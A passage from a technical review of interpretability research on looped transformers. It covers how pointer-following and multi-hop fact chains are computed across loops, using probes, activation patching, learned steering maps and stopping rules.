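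The run with the missing hops is harder to interpret because it still answered 99% of eight-hop walks correctly. On four-hop walks, its peak probe scores for the three intermediate nodes were 0.80, 0.33 and 0.30, whereas a regular run scored 0.95 or more for each. The two scores near 0.3 are too low to count as readable but well above zero, so the state contains some information about those nodes.

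One possible explanation is that this run moved at different speeds on different walks. The probes are fitted to thousands of walks at once, so if hop 2 happened at loop 4 on some walks and loop 8 on others, no single loop would give a high score. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* found such differences in speed within one trained model. The run may also have kept the nodes at another position, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

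### What the output layer shows

Sesodia and colleagues also applied the logit lens after each loop. In the clearest run, which had eight loops, the model gave the fourth node a probability of 0.53 after loop 4. The match between loop number and node position became stronger as the walk went on, and after loop 7 the model gave the seventh node a probability of 1.00.

The output layer never gave more than 0.10 of its probability to nodes that the walk had already passed, but linear probes could still read a node for about two loops after the walk passed it. The state therefore contains the last few nodes at once, but in this run only the current one is in a form that the output layer reads as an answer.

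In all but one run per loop budget, the output layer produced only the final answer, and in models with four or eight loops that answer was not reliably correct until the last loop. Training can explain this, because the loss scores only the output after the last loop. Earlier states have to be usable by the next loop, but they don't have to be in the format of an answer. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why a study of Huginn that used only output-layer readings found little evidence of a step-by-step chain.

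### Finishing another prompt's walk

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the models use these states by patching activations between prompts that describe the same ring but start at different nodes. In their example, the original walk starts at 3 and ends at 9, while the donor walk starts at 0 and ends at 7. If the later loops continue from a donor state copied after loop 2, the model should answer 7.

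They copied the states at the last token before the answer and at the first digit of the answer. The second position matters because nodes 10 to 15 have two digits. When they copied only the first position, the first digit changed to the donor's, but the second digit did so in less than a tenth of cases. The model produces the second digit from the position of the first digit, which evidently has its own record of the walk.

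These are the results for six-hop walks in the model with eight loops:

| Training run | Answers that match the donor's walk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, but only when copying after loop 6 or later |
| 2 and 3 | 100% when copying after loop 2 or later |
| 4 | 97% when copying after loop 2, at least 99.8% after later loops |
| 5 | 46 to 70% |

The model from the fifth run answered only 76% of six-hop walks correctly even without any copying. An untrained model gave neither the original answer nor the donor's.

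The early copies are the most informative. After loop 2, probes in this model can typically read only the first hop of a four-hop walk, so the copied state probably didn't contain the answer yet. The remaining loops still had to complete most of the donor's walk, and in three of the five runs they almost always did. This is good evidence that the state at these two positions determines which walk the model finishes.

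But the experiment doesn't show which part of the state matters. The copied vectors may include the donor's start node as well as the node reached so far. Because both prompts have the same ring, later loops would arrive at the donor's answer from either node.

### Combining two different rings

A second experiment separates these possibilities by using prompts with the same start node but different rings. For example, the donor's ring might lead from 3 to 5 to 8, while the original ring leads from 8 to 14 to 1. After two hops, the donor's state should hold node 8. If the later loops take the current node and look up its successor, they should continue from 8 in the original ring, and a four-hop walk should end at 1, which is not the answer to either prompt.

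The models almost never did this. On six-hop walks, only run 1 of the five eight-loop runs gave the combined answer more often than chance (about 6%), reaching 19% when the state came from after loop 5. The other four stayed at or below 6%, as did every run of the 16-loop model on eight-hop walks. Run 1 was also the slowest to follow the donor in the first experiment.

This is the most serious gap in the evidence for the use claim. A pointer-following program would pass this test easily, because its next step depends only on the current node, the number of hops left and the edge list. The trained models' later loops evidently depend on other information as well.

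One candidate is the location of the next edge, which a state could identify by its place in the prompt instead of by the name of the node. That would work when the donor's prompt lists the same edges in the same places, but in a prompt with another ring, the same place would hold an unrelated edge. The state might also contain nodes further along the donor's walk, which would conflict with the original ring.

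The failure could also come partly from how the experiment counts hops. The expected answer assumes that the model takes exactly one hop per loop, so the state after loop 2 holds the second node. But the probes often found the first hop only at the end of loop 2. In the example, the copied state would then hold 5 instead of 8, and a model that correctly continued from 5 would be marked wrong. Comparing the models' answers with every way of dividing the hops between the two rings would show how much this matters.

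### Looped and untied models at three learning rates

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found that looped models nearly match untied models of the same effective depth on several synthetic tasks, including one that involves following a chain of hops. The looped models would be expected to do slightly worse, because an untied model could learn the same weights in every block, so weight tying only restricts what a network can do.

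Sesodia and colleagues instead found cases where the looped model does much better. They compared a four-layer block looped eight times with an untied 32-layer model that has eight times as many parameters. A run counts as solving the task if it reaches 80% accuracy on every walk length from 1 to 15. The result depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights:

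| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The second row shows that the untied model can represent and learn a solution, so the looped model's advantage in the first row is not decisive. The difference between five successes and four could easily be chance. At the rate of 0.0003, the looped model still learned somewhat faster, solving the task after an average of 45,000 steps compared with 55,000 for the untied model. The looped model clearly works across a wider range of learning rates here, with many fewer parameters.

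More training at 0.001 would probably not have helped the untied model. After the curriculum reached its full range at step 30,000, the model's training loss barely fell over the remaining 70,000 steps.

At this learning rate, the team also tried many other combinations of block size and loop count. No model with an effective depth of 8 layers or fewer solved the task. At an effective depth of 32 layers, models that looped 4, 8 or 16 times succeeded in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block looped twice always failed. At an effective depth of 16 layers, blocks looped four or eight times succeeded in two of five runs, while an eight-layer block looped twice and an untied model always failed. The task therefore requires a minimum depth and, at this learning rate, a block that loops more than twice.

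The looped model's success counts are also slightly inflated. During training, the team tested each model on the last of five queries, with the correct answers to the first four already in the prompt. The queries can repeat a start node, so a model that only copied earlier answers would score about 36%. One of the five looped runs trained at 0.001 passed the 80% threshold but answered only 65% of four-hop walks correctly when they came first in the prompt.

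### Other differences between the models

The two kinds of model differed in more than weight tying. Only the looped models received a learned vector for the loop number, and only they started training with the output weights of each attention and feed-forward part set to zero. Each part therefore adds nothing to the state at first, and the network passes its input along unchanged, which often makes deep networks easier to train.

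Sesodia and colleagues tested the first difference by retraining the looped model without the loop vectors. Three of four runs still solved the task, and their hops became readable in the right order. The effect of the starting weights is still unknown. A simple check would be to give the untied model the same starting weights, which could matter most at the high learning rate where that model failed.

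There are also theoretical reasons to expect the two kinds of model to work best at different learning rates. *Loop-μP* (2026), a study of how to train looped transformers stably, explains that training changes a looped model's shared weights in every loop at once. The effects on the state add up in the same direction, whereas changes from separate layers point in independent directions. This seems to call for a lower learning rate in the looped model, yet here the looped model tolerated higher rates than the model with separate layers. Either way, comparing the two at a single learning rate is not enough to show which architecture is better at a task.

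Allen-Zhu's results also suggest that untied transformers may fail at long walks for reasons that have little to do with whether their layers share weights. On much larger rings, a 12-layer transformer could manage only about four hops. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it and increase the number of parameters by about 0.5%. With them, models with at most 12 layers could handle walks of 8 hops in one version of the task and 16 in another. Allen-Zhu trained each model at four learning rates, reported the best result, and interpreted the improvement as faster learning, not as a new capability.

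### When the untied model's hops appear

With a learning rate of 0.0003, both kinds of model solve the task, so we can compare how they do it. The following table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk becomes readable. One loop of the looped model is four layers. The last two rows come from untied models that Sesodia and colleagues trained at 0.001 with an extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24.

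| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Untied with extra losses, run 1 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Untied with extra losses, run 2 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

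In the looped model, the nodes become readable in order, several layers apart. In the first untied run, nothing is readable for the first 25 layers, and the whole walk then appears between layers 26 and 30. The other two untied runs are less extreme. In one, the first hop becomes readable at layer 17, and in the other, the answer becomes readable one layer before the third hop. All three untied runs answered at least 98% of these walks correctly.

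The first 25 layers of the untied model probably contribute to the computation. The probes read only the last token before the answer, so they would miss any work done at the positions of the edges. Allen-Zhu reports preliminary signs that untied models process the ring before they reach the first query. An untied model could, for example, compute where two hops lead from each node and use these two-hop pointers once the start node is given.

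Other results on untied transformers fit this explanation. The models with Canon layers followed 16 hops with at most 12 layers, so they must have covered more than one hop per layer on average. Sanford and colleagues examined the attention patterns of untied models trained on a related task and found that sufficiently deep ones use the doubling principle.

However, doubling alone would not explain the probe results. A model could cover four hops in two jumps of two, which would skip the third node, but the third node becomes readable in all the untied runs that solved the task. Probing the edge positions would show whether the untied models prepare longer pointers there. The looped models are worth probing there too, because they could be working in parallel at other positions even though the last token advances one hop at a time.

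### Does weight tying cause the steps?

The runs at a learning rate of 0.0003 are the best evidence that it does. The two kinds of model had the same task, curriculum and effective depth, and both learned to answer correctly, but only the looped ones spread the walk over their depth. A plausible reason is that a shared block has to work on its own output, so a block that reads the current node and writes the next one can complete the walk by repeating that step. The layers of an untied model can specialize, and the final loss doesn't require the early ones to advance the walk at the position where the answer will appear.

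The experiment with extra losses shows that weight tying isn't necessary. With these losses, two of five untied runs solved the task at a learning rate where none had before, and their hops became readable from layer 10 or 16 on. The steps were less even than in the looped model, but the walk no longer took place only in the last few layers.

The extra losses trained the model to predict the usual next token, including the final answer, at three earlier points in the network, without supplying the intermediate nodes. A one-hop walk can be finished by layer 8, while a long one may take until layer 24 or later. Rewarding early answers to short walks may therefore lead the model to take the first hops in early layers, and longer walks can then build on those hops. A looped model may learn to do the same without extra losses, because it has to reuse the weights that take the first hop.

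Weight tying also does not guarantee steps that can be read with a probe. The run with 16 loops and six missing hops had fully shared weights and the same training as the two regular runs, so the random starting point can evidently determine whether readable steps appear.

Experiments on stored facts also suggest that both weight tying and training matter. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reports that when untied models recall single facts, the facts likewise become readable only near the end, and that supervising every loop of a looped model changes when facts become readable.

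Sesodia and colleagues probed only four of their configurations, none of which looped a block just twice. If such a model learned the task at a lower learning rate, probing its states could show how much repetition is needed to spread the hops out. The effect of sharing weights would be much easier to isolate if an untied model, a twice-looped model and an eight-times-looped model all trained successfully at the same learning rate.

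### A small test with 32 nodes

With only 16 nodes, the experiments can't require more than eight sequential steps. Sesodia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on rings of 32 nodes, where up to 15 hops forward is always the shorter way. They trained three runs of each model at the learning rate of 0.0003 and recorded the longest walk up to which each run had at least 80% accuracy at every length:

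| Model | Longest walk solved in each run |
|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | 6, 0 and 1 hops |
| Untied, 32 layers | 1, 1 and 1 hops |

An untied four-layer model, with about as many parameters as the looped one, also got no further than one hop in four runs.

The looped model's advantage here comes from one of three runs. The other two did no better than the untied models, and one of them could not reliably follow even one hop. The best run reached six hops, fewer than the eight that looped models solved on the smaller ring. It had eight loops, so at one hop per loop it could not have finished the longest walks, which were 15 hops.

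Most of these runs failed at the first or second hop, before the length of the walk could matter. At that stage the model has to find one edge among 32 and then use the result to find another. Longer training on one-hop walks might get more runs past this stage, much as training on pairs of elements allowed Zhang and colleagues' models to learn S5. Until more runs learn the basic lookup, the 32-node test can't show whether looped models are better at long walks.

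## Steering one loop to take one hop or two

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on running products work at a nearly constant speed set by their training budget, and Sesodia and colleagues saw a similar effect of the budget on permutation walks. Wu and colleagues, in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, instead changed the number of hops per loop after training. They kept the block's weights fixed and altered only the state entering the next loop.

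### Readouts on a ring of ten nodes

The task is again to follow pointers, now with ten nodes and one to eight hops. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer block in seventeen runs, twelve with eight loops and five with six. They scored only the answer after the last loop.

They then gave each model eight-hop walks on rings of ten nodes and applied its output layer after every loop. The table shows how many hops from the start the most common readout was, counting back from the correct answer at the last loop:

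| Training runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loops, five runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 loops, two runs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 loops, one run | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 loops, one run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 loops, three runs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| 6 loops, one run | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |

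The other four runs were less regular. The models in Wu and colleagues' main figure eventually settled on the answer and kept it when run for up to 16 loops.

The steady one-hop and steady two-hop patterns come from separately trained models with different weights, so they don't show one model changing its pace. The third and last rows are better evidence of that, because the readout moves two nodes in some loops and one in others. The two-hop models also differ from the budget law's prediction. With eight loops, one hop per loop is enough, but two of the runs took two hops per loop and then stopped advancing.

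These readouts are only a rough guide to what each loop does, because each number summarizes 5,120 walks. Also, on a ring of ten nodes, the jump from node 1 to node 8 could equally be three hops backward.

### A linear map before the next loop

To control the pace directly, Wu and colleagues inserted a learned map J between two loops. Instead of applying the block F directly to the state h_t, the model then computes

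h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))

J applies the same linear function to the vector h of every token:

J(h) = h(D + AB) + b

The vectors have 256 entries. The diagonal matrix D rescales each entry separately, b is a learned offset, and the matrices A (256 × 48) and B (48 × 256) allow limited mixing between entries. Training adjusts only J's 25,088 parameters.

The main experiment uses the six-loop model from the last row of the table. Suppose an eight-hop walk ends at node u, and the next two nodes are v and w. The model runs its six loops to find u. Then J changes the state, and the block runs once more. Wu and colleagues trained one map to make this extra loop produce v and another to make it produce w.

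On graphs absent from the training data of both the model and the maps, the one-hop map produced v in 99.6% of cases and the two-hop map produced w in 98.2%. Without a map, the extra loop already produced v in 48.2% of cases, so the one-hop map made an existing behavior reliable.

The same weights can thus take one hop or two in a single loop on the same prompt, depending on the state they receive, so weight tying alone doesn't fix the number of steps per loop. The state after loop 5 may not hold step 5, even if an earlier loop of the same model took exactly one step. However, J produces states that the model might never reach by itself. The experiment therefore shows what the block can do, and the readouts are still the only evidence of what it does without intervention.

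### Reusing the maps

If J controls how many hops a loop takes in general, applying it again before the next loop should continue the walk. Applying the one-hop map before each of two loops reached the right node in 93.6% of cases. Leaving out the second map reduced this to 48.3%. Other combinations were less accurate, and their order mattered. One hop followed by two gave 65.3%, while two hops followed by one gave 74.5%, although both should end at the same node.

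Control soon broke down when the maps were applied repeatedly. In a separate test on 512 new graphs, accuracy at the third extra loop was 56.3% with repeated one-hop maps and 23.6% with repeated two-hop maps. After eight extra loops with a mixture of the two maps, accuracy was 10.1%, about what random guessing among ten nodes would give. Always answering u would have scored 17.1%, because some of the longer walks return to u.

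The maps had learned to control only one loop. Training them over more loops extended the range in which they worked, but accuracy still fell beyond the loops used in training. Wu and colleagues trained maps for twelve models with eight-node graphs to continue the walk through loop 16. On new rings, average accuracy was 97.4% over loops 9 to 16 and 35.1% over loops 17 to 32.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that in looped language models, when the state was changed only at loop 2, later loops partly restored the original answer. This suggests that such a change has to be repeated at every loop. In the graph models, J acts before every extra loop, but accuracy still falls. Wu and colleagues suggest that long walks also need states that stay compatible with repeated control. Each controlled loop may move the state a little further from the states the map learned to process.

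A small error in pace can also build up. Wu and colleagues trained three parity models with one loop per bit. In one of them, the answer was readable about one loop earlier for every additional 100 bits, so on long strings the answer at the scheduled loop was often wrong. A map reduced this drift to about 0.2 loops and raised accuracy on strings of 101 to 500 bits from 45.1% to 73.7%. But the same map lowered accuracy on longer strings, and it increased the drift in another model.

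### Where the block looks and what it finds

An attention head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to the other positions. The head uses these weights to average the positions' contents, called values, and the result is its output. Wu and colleagues copied patterns and outputs between runs separately to see which carries the effect of J.

Take two prompts with different graphs, and use the one-hop map in both. In the first graph, the walk has reached C and the edge is C → D, so the model answers D. In the second, the walk has reached A, and the graph contains A → B and C → E, so the model answers B. What happens to the second run's answer depends on what it receives from the first:

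- With the first run's attention pattern, it should look at the edge that starts at C. In its own graph that edge leads to E, so the answer should change from B to E.
- With the first run's head output, it gets what the first run found there, so the answer should change from B to D.

Averaged over three six-loop models, the answer was E in 77.8% of the pattern patches and D in 80.9% of the output patches. Wu and colleagues chose these models because their readouts mixed one-hop and two-hop moves, so the averages don't represent a typical training run.

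They also copied patterns between runs on the same prompt. Copying the pattern from a run with the one-hop map into a run without a map raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. The pattern therefore carries part of the map's effect, but other parts of the state also matter.

The most direct test swapped patterns between a one-hop run and a two-hop run, while each run kept its own values. The two-hop pattern raised the share of two-hop answers in the one-hop run from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the one-hop pattern raised the share of one-hop answers in the two-hop run from 0.5% to 78.5%.

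These patches were in the second of the block's two layers. To answer w, that layer has to read the edge from v to w, so the model must already have identified v. The copied pattern passes on the location of that edge, so the patches show how the choice between one hop and two reaches the answer, but not how the model finds v. The first layer might look v up, or the state might already contain v before the extra loop.

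### Passing a letter in Ouro

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in English with Ouro-2.6B, which has a 48-layer block according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). The prompt contains ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" in shuffled order and asks who has the letter after a given number of transfers.

They first fine-tuned Ouro on one to four transfers with four loops. They then froze it and trained a larger map, with 4.2 million parameters, on one to eight transfers. The map acts before loops 2, 3 and 4. All the tests below ask for eight transfers, so the model needs an average of two per loop:

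| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| No map | 0 |
| With the map | 251 |
| No map, with attention patterns from the run with the map | 248 |
| No map, with values from the run with the map | 0 |
| No map, with patterns from an unrelated graph | 0 |
| With the map, but patterns from the run without it | 0 |

Patching only 16 attention heads at loop 4 was enough to transfer almost the whole effect. The first experiment, with the five nodes A to E, also worked in Ouro, where pattern patches produced E in 71.1% of cases and output patches produced D in 93.8%.

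All 16 heads are in the last seven layers of the last loop. By that stage, the run with the map has probably computed who passes the letter on for the eighth time, and its attention pattern points to the sentence about that person. The patched run only has to read the name at the end of that sentence, so its 248 correct answers don't mean that it followed eight transfers itself. They are strong evidence that the answer depends on where these heads attend, but they reveal little about how the earlier loops covered seven transfers.

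*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) found a similar role for attention in the released Ouro models, without fine-tuning or a learned map. The prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours, and ask questions such as which colour is in Bob's box. The model has to find Bob's box first and then its colour. Ouro often answers incorrectly after loop 1 but correctly after loop 3.

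Mu and Wang replaced the loop 1 queries at the last position of the prompt with those from loop 3. Queries are the vectors that determine which positions it attends to. This corrected 90% of such errors in Ouro-1.4B and 97% in Ouro-2.6B, while queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about chance. The information at the earlier positions still came from loop 1, so the first loop had evidently stored enough to answer the question, but the last position had attended to the wrong place. On natural questions, the effect was much weaker in Ouro-2.6B and absent in Ouro-1.4B.

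### Does the map do the work itself?

If a hop needs a new lookup, J is unlikely to learn to take it and leave the frozen block to just pass on the result. J changes each token's vector separately, so only the block's attention can fetch an edge from elsewhere in the prompt.

J could still bring out a node that is already hidden in the state at the answer position. Wu and colleagues checked this by applying the output layer right after J, before the block ran. In sequences that mixed one-hop and two-hop maps, the correct node appeared at the second map in 0.66% of cases before the block ran and 78.9% after. J therefore does not write the finished answer in a readable form, but it may still rearrange hidden information for the block to decode.

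A test with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model whose layers Wu and colleagues turned into a loop, separates the two parts further. They trained it on repeated operations such as doubling a number or moving to the next day of the week. After four loops with a map, they continued in different ways on problems of five to eight steps. These are the accuracies in percent:

| How the run continues | Doubling | Weekdays | All five tasks |
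|---|---|---|---|
| Map and block | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.7 |
| Block only | 3.9 | 61.7 | 28.6 |
| Map only | 4.7 | 78.1 | 31.3 |
| No further loops | 3.1 | 52.3 | 25.6 |

How much J contributes depends on the task. Doubling clearly needs both the map and J, but on the weekday task the map alone improved accuracy by 26 percentage points, perhaps because a linear function can rotate seven possible answers without J.

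Even if the block does the lookup, it may not have learned to do so in training. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the random starting weights of two-layer transformers and trained only the layers that encode the input and decode the output. Their wide models got 100% on ten-digit addition and on finding the value paired with a marker in a list. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single random attention layer can approximate a broad class of functions if suitable vectors are added to its input. J is more restricted because it adds no tokens, but the success of a trained map in front of a frozen block is still weak evidence that the block had learned the skill. Fitting J to a block with random weights would test this directly.

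Wu and colleagues instead compared blocks with different training. They trained five pairs of eight-loop models on eight-hop walks. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights and training examples, but one had a target only for the final answer, while the other also had a target for each hop. They then fitted the same kind of map to both and ran one extra loop:

| Training targets | Without a map | One-hop map (%) | Two-hop map (%) |
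|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| Every hop | Moves one hop | 100.0 | 13.2 |

The one-hop result for the models trained with a target for every hop is expected, because they take one hop without any map. The two-hop results are more informative: the models trained on the final answer alone did better in all five pairs, although the other models had learned to take single hops perfectly. If J alone produced the two-hop results, the block's training should matter much less.

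The six-loop models also support the conclusion that repeated control works best when it matches the block's existing pace. In the test on new graphs, the three models whose readouts moved two nodes per loop reached the right node in 85 to 98% of cases after two two-hop maps, but in only 18 to 23% after two one-hop maps. The model that mixed both speeds did so in 68% of cases after two two-hop maps and 94% after two one-hop maps.

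Neither comparison proves that a block lacks the computation the map failed to produce. Different training also changes the form of the states, and a more flexible map might succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the maps and fitting procedure they tested.

Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in Ouro on a task where each step deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring opposites from a list of words. From "hot near far cold", the first step removes "near far" and the second removes "hot cold". They trained one model to make one deletion per loop over four loops, and another only to name the pair removed at a requested step, from the first to the fourth. With a map and only four loops, the model trained on final answers correctly answered 98.0% of requests for the fifth to eighth deletions, compared with 7.8% for the model trained step by step. They trained only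 one model of each kind, so chance may account for part of the gap, but it is in the same direction as the two-hop results in all five pairs of graph models.

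## Chains of facts stored in the weights

In the pointer-following tasks, the prompt lists every edge of the graph, so the model can look up each hop in its input. If the prompt asks for the sister of Mia's teacher and says nothing else about these people, the model must recall both facts from its weights. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to do this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*.

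Each invented fact links one entity to another through a relation, for example Mia → teacher → Omar or Omar → sister → Lena. The training data includes both single facts and questions that chain several of them. The prompt for a two-hop question is "Mia, teacher, sister", and the model must answer "Lena" without writing down Omar, the bridge entity.

### Facts stored too early in the network

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) explain why this is hard for an untied model. They trained an eight-layer transformer on about 40,000 single facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

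The model eventually answered nearly all new questions about the 95%, but only after training about 50 times as long as it took to fit the training questions. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking. On questions that chain two isolated facts, the model's accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

The logit lens and activation patching suggested a reason. The model finds the bridge entity in its lower layers, up to about layer 5, and looks up the second fact in the layers above. It stores the name of Omar's sister in the lower layers, but it has already passed them by the time it finds Omar. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and training rewards such a copy only if the fact is the second hop of some training question, which isolated facts never are.

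A looped model reuses the same layers in each loop, so one copy of each fact can serve both hops. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four. The model then began to answer questions about isolated facts, although it learned these questions much more slowly than the others.

### Two hops in a looped model

Kohli and colleagues compared a looped four-layer block with an untied eight-layer model on two-hop questions. The looped model first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about familiar facts, and finally learned to chain isolated facts, which the untied model never did.

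They applied the logit lens at the position of the first relation, where the bridge should appear, and at the second relation, where the model gives its answer. For familiar facts, the untied model's bridge was readable by about layer 5. For isolated facts, it was readable only from layer 7 on, which left almost no layers for the second lookup, and the answer never became readable. Wang and colleagues' model, by contrast, found the bridge by layer 5 in both cases and lacked only the second fact. In the looped model, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected if a later loop looks up the second fact.

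To test for a causal effect, Kohli and colleagues changed the start entity and the first relation, then restored the original state at the first relation's position, one layer at a time. In the looped model, restoring it at any layer of the first loop affected the final answer. The later loops therefore use information from that position, but not necessarily the bridge, because in the earliest layers the restored state may contain little more than the original question.

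Niu (2026) points out in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* that the looped models in this comparison also gained effective depth as the number of loops grew. Niu kept the depth at 12 layers and found that sharing weights still helped. A three-layer block looped four times learned to chain isolated facts in all five runs, while an untied 12-layer model failed in all five. Success required only 10% accuracy, but guessing would give about 0.4%.

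Niu's second experiment makes it less certain that the looped model rereads one stored fact. Niu edited the weights to change a single fact, for example making Mia's teacher Ines instead of Omar. The looped models always gave the new answer to the direct question. But when asked for the sister of Mia's teacher, they named Ines's sister in only 4 to 30% of cases, depending on the run. The untied models did so in at most 3%, and looped models with a separate memory for facts in 78 to 92%. The edit may have changed what the looped model outputs at the end without changing what it retrieves in the first loop. Niu did not search the looped models for a better place to edit, so one may exist.

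### A readable bridge and a wrong answer

Even when the output layer can read the bridge entity, the next loop may make little use of it. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two loops on two sets of 500 entities that shared only their relations. The training data included two-hop questions about the first set but only single facts about the second.

After loop 1, the output layer gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 for both sets, but the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second. Checking only the state after loop 1 would have shown a perfect match with the algorithm.

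The problem was how the state represented the bridge. In the first loop, the block receives entities as token embeddings, their fixed input vectors. In the second, it receives a hidden state that is only partly aligned with the bridge's embedding (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). Fu and colleagues mixed the hidden state and the embedding in roughly equal parts at the bridge's position before loop 2. Accuracy on both sets rose to nearly 100% without further training, so the block already had the facts it needed for the second hop.

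They then built a model that mixes embeddings into the state after every loop except the last. It reached about 65% on three-hop questions about the second set, while an ordinary looped model stayed near zero. Small mismatches in form seem to add up over a chain, which makes the longer chains in Kohli and colleagues' experiments more surprising.

### More hops than loops

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, which gives 2,000 single facts. Training began with short chains and added one hop whenever the model got at least 95% of unseen chains of the current length right. A model's learnable depth is the longest chain it could learn this way.

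Each model ran a four-layer block for a fixed number of loops, whether the chain had two hops or sixteen. These are the learnable depths for three of the models, with the averages that follow from them:

| Loops in training | Layers applied | Hops learned | Hops per loop | Hops per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 13 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 28 | 16 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

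The number of hops clearly exceeds the number of loops, and the eighth loop did not add a hop. These models took about two layers per hop, whereas those of Sesodia and colleagues took about three to four on permutation walks. Each hop in those walks required a search through the prompt, but here the relations are in the right order and the facts are in the weights.

A model that averages two hops per loop could take one hop in some loops and three in others. It could also memorize two-hop combinations and treat each as a single fact. With 200 entities and 10 relations, there are only 20,000 two-hop chains, and Kohli and colleagues generated 15,000 of them for their experiments. Checking these possibilities would require reading the intermediate entities after every loop of a long chain, as Sesodia and colleagues did for their walks.

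An earlier version of the experiment shows that such averages can be misleading. Models with only four loops learned chains of 40 hops, or 2.5 hops per layer, and did well even on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced individual states in a 60-hop run with states from another chain. Only replacements near the end of the list of relations had much effect, so the model was not using most of the chain.

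The model could do this because different entities often led to the same one. If Mia and Ben have the same teacher, the question "teacher, sister" has the same answer for both, and after many hops the starting point hardly matters. In the final version, every relation is a permutation, so it never leads from two different entities to the same one, and the model has to take the whole chain into account.

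The training times suggest that at least the model Kohli and colleagues examined most closely, which was trained with a randomly varying number of loops, learned a general rule. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but few additional steps to reach 19. A version that had learned 20 hops exceeded 90% accuracy on 21-hop chains after 50 steps of training on those chains alone.

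### Extra loops for longer chains

When run with the number of loops used in training, none of the models could handle chains much longer than those they had learned. Extra loops increased the longest chain the six-loop model could handle from 13 to 17 hops, and the eight-loop model's from 16 to 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer didn't benefit. Untied models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth and never solved chains longer than those in training.

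The eight-loop model had also trained on longer chains than the six-loop model, which could explain its advantage. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained both on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra loops at test time, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model 19, so training with more loops helps even when the data are the same.

One possible reason is that 12 hops in six loops require an average of two per loop, compared with 1.5 in eight loops. In Zhang and colleagues' group-product experiments, models that had to work faster in training also did worse on longer inputs. But a model with a varying number of loops also reached 19 hops, although it often had fewer loops, so the required speed can't be the whole explanation.

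These results are better evidence for the growth claim than those from binary arithmetic, where Fan and colleagues set the loop count according to input length. Here, short and long chains had the same loop budget in training, so the benefit longer chains get from extra loops must come from what the block learned. But longer chains also have longer prompts, so the growth could partly reflect the loops needed to move information from one position to the next.

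### Stopping when the answer is stable and confident

A stopping rule can measure how many loops each chain gets. The looped language model Huginn can stop when its output barely changes from one loop to the next. If p_t is the probability distribution over answers after loop t, the condition is

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) < ε

Kohli and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and found that this rule often stopped their models too early. The output can be stable because the model has finished or because it has not yet begun to narrow down the answer. For example, if a long chain leaves all 200 entities equally likely after both loop 3 and loop 4, the change is zero and the rule stops the model before it has an answer.

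They therefore added a second condition, that the entropy of the output must be below 3:

H(p_t) = −Σ p_t(v) ln p_t(v) < 3

The sum runs over all possible answers v. Entropy is zero when the model gives one answer all the probability and about 5.3 when 200 answers are equally likely, so the model in the example would now continue under the rule. The threshold is still loose, because an entropy of 3 corresponds to about 20 equally likely answers, so the rule also needs the first condition.

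With both conditions, the average number of loops rose with the number of hops, and accuracy was higher than with the first condition alone. Unlike the halting units of ACT and PonderNet, this rule isn't used in training, so it can't change what the loops compute.

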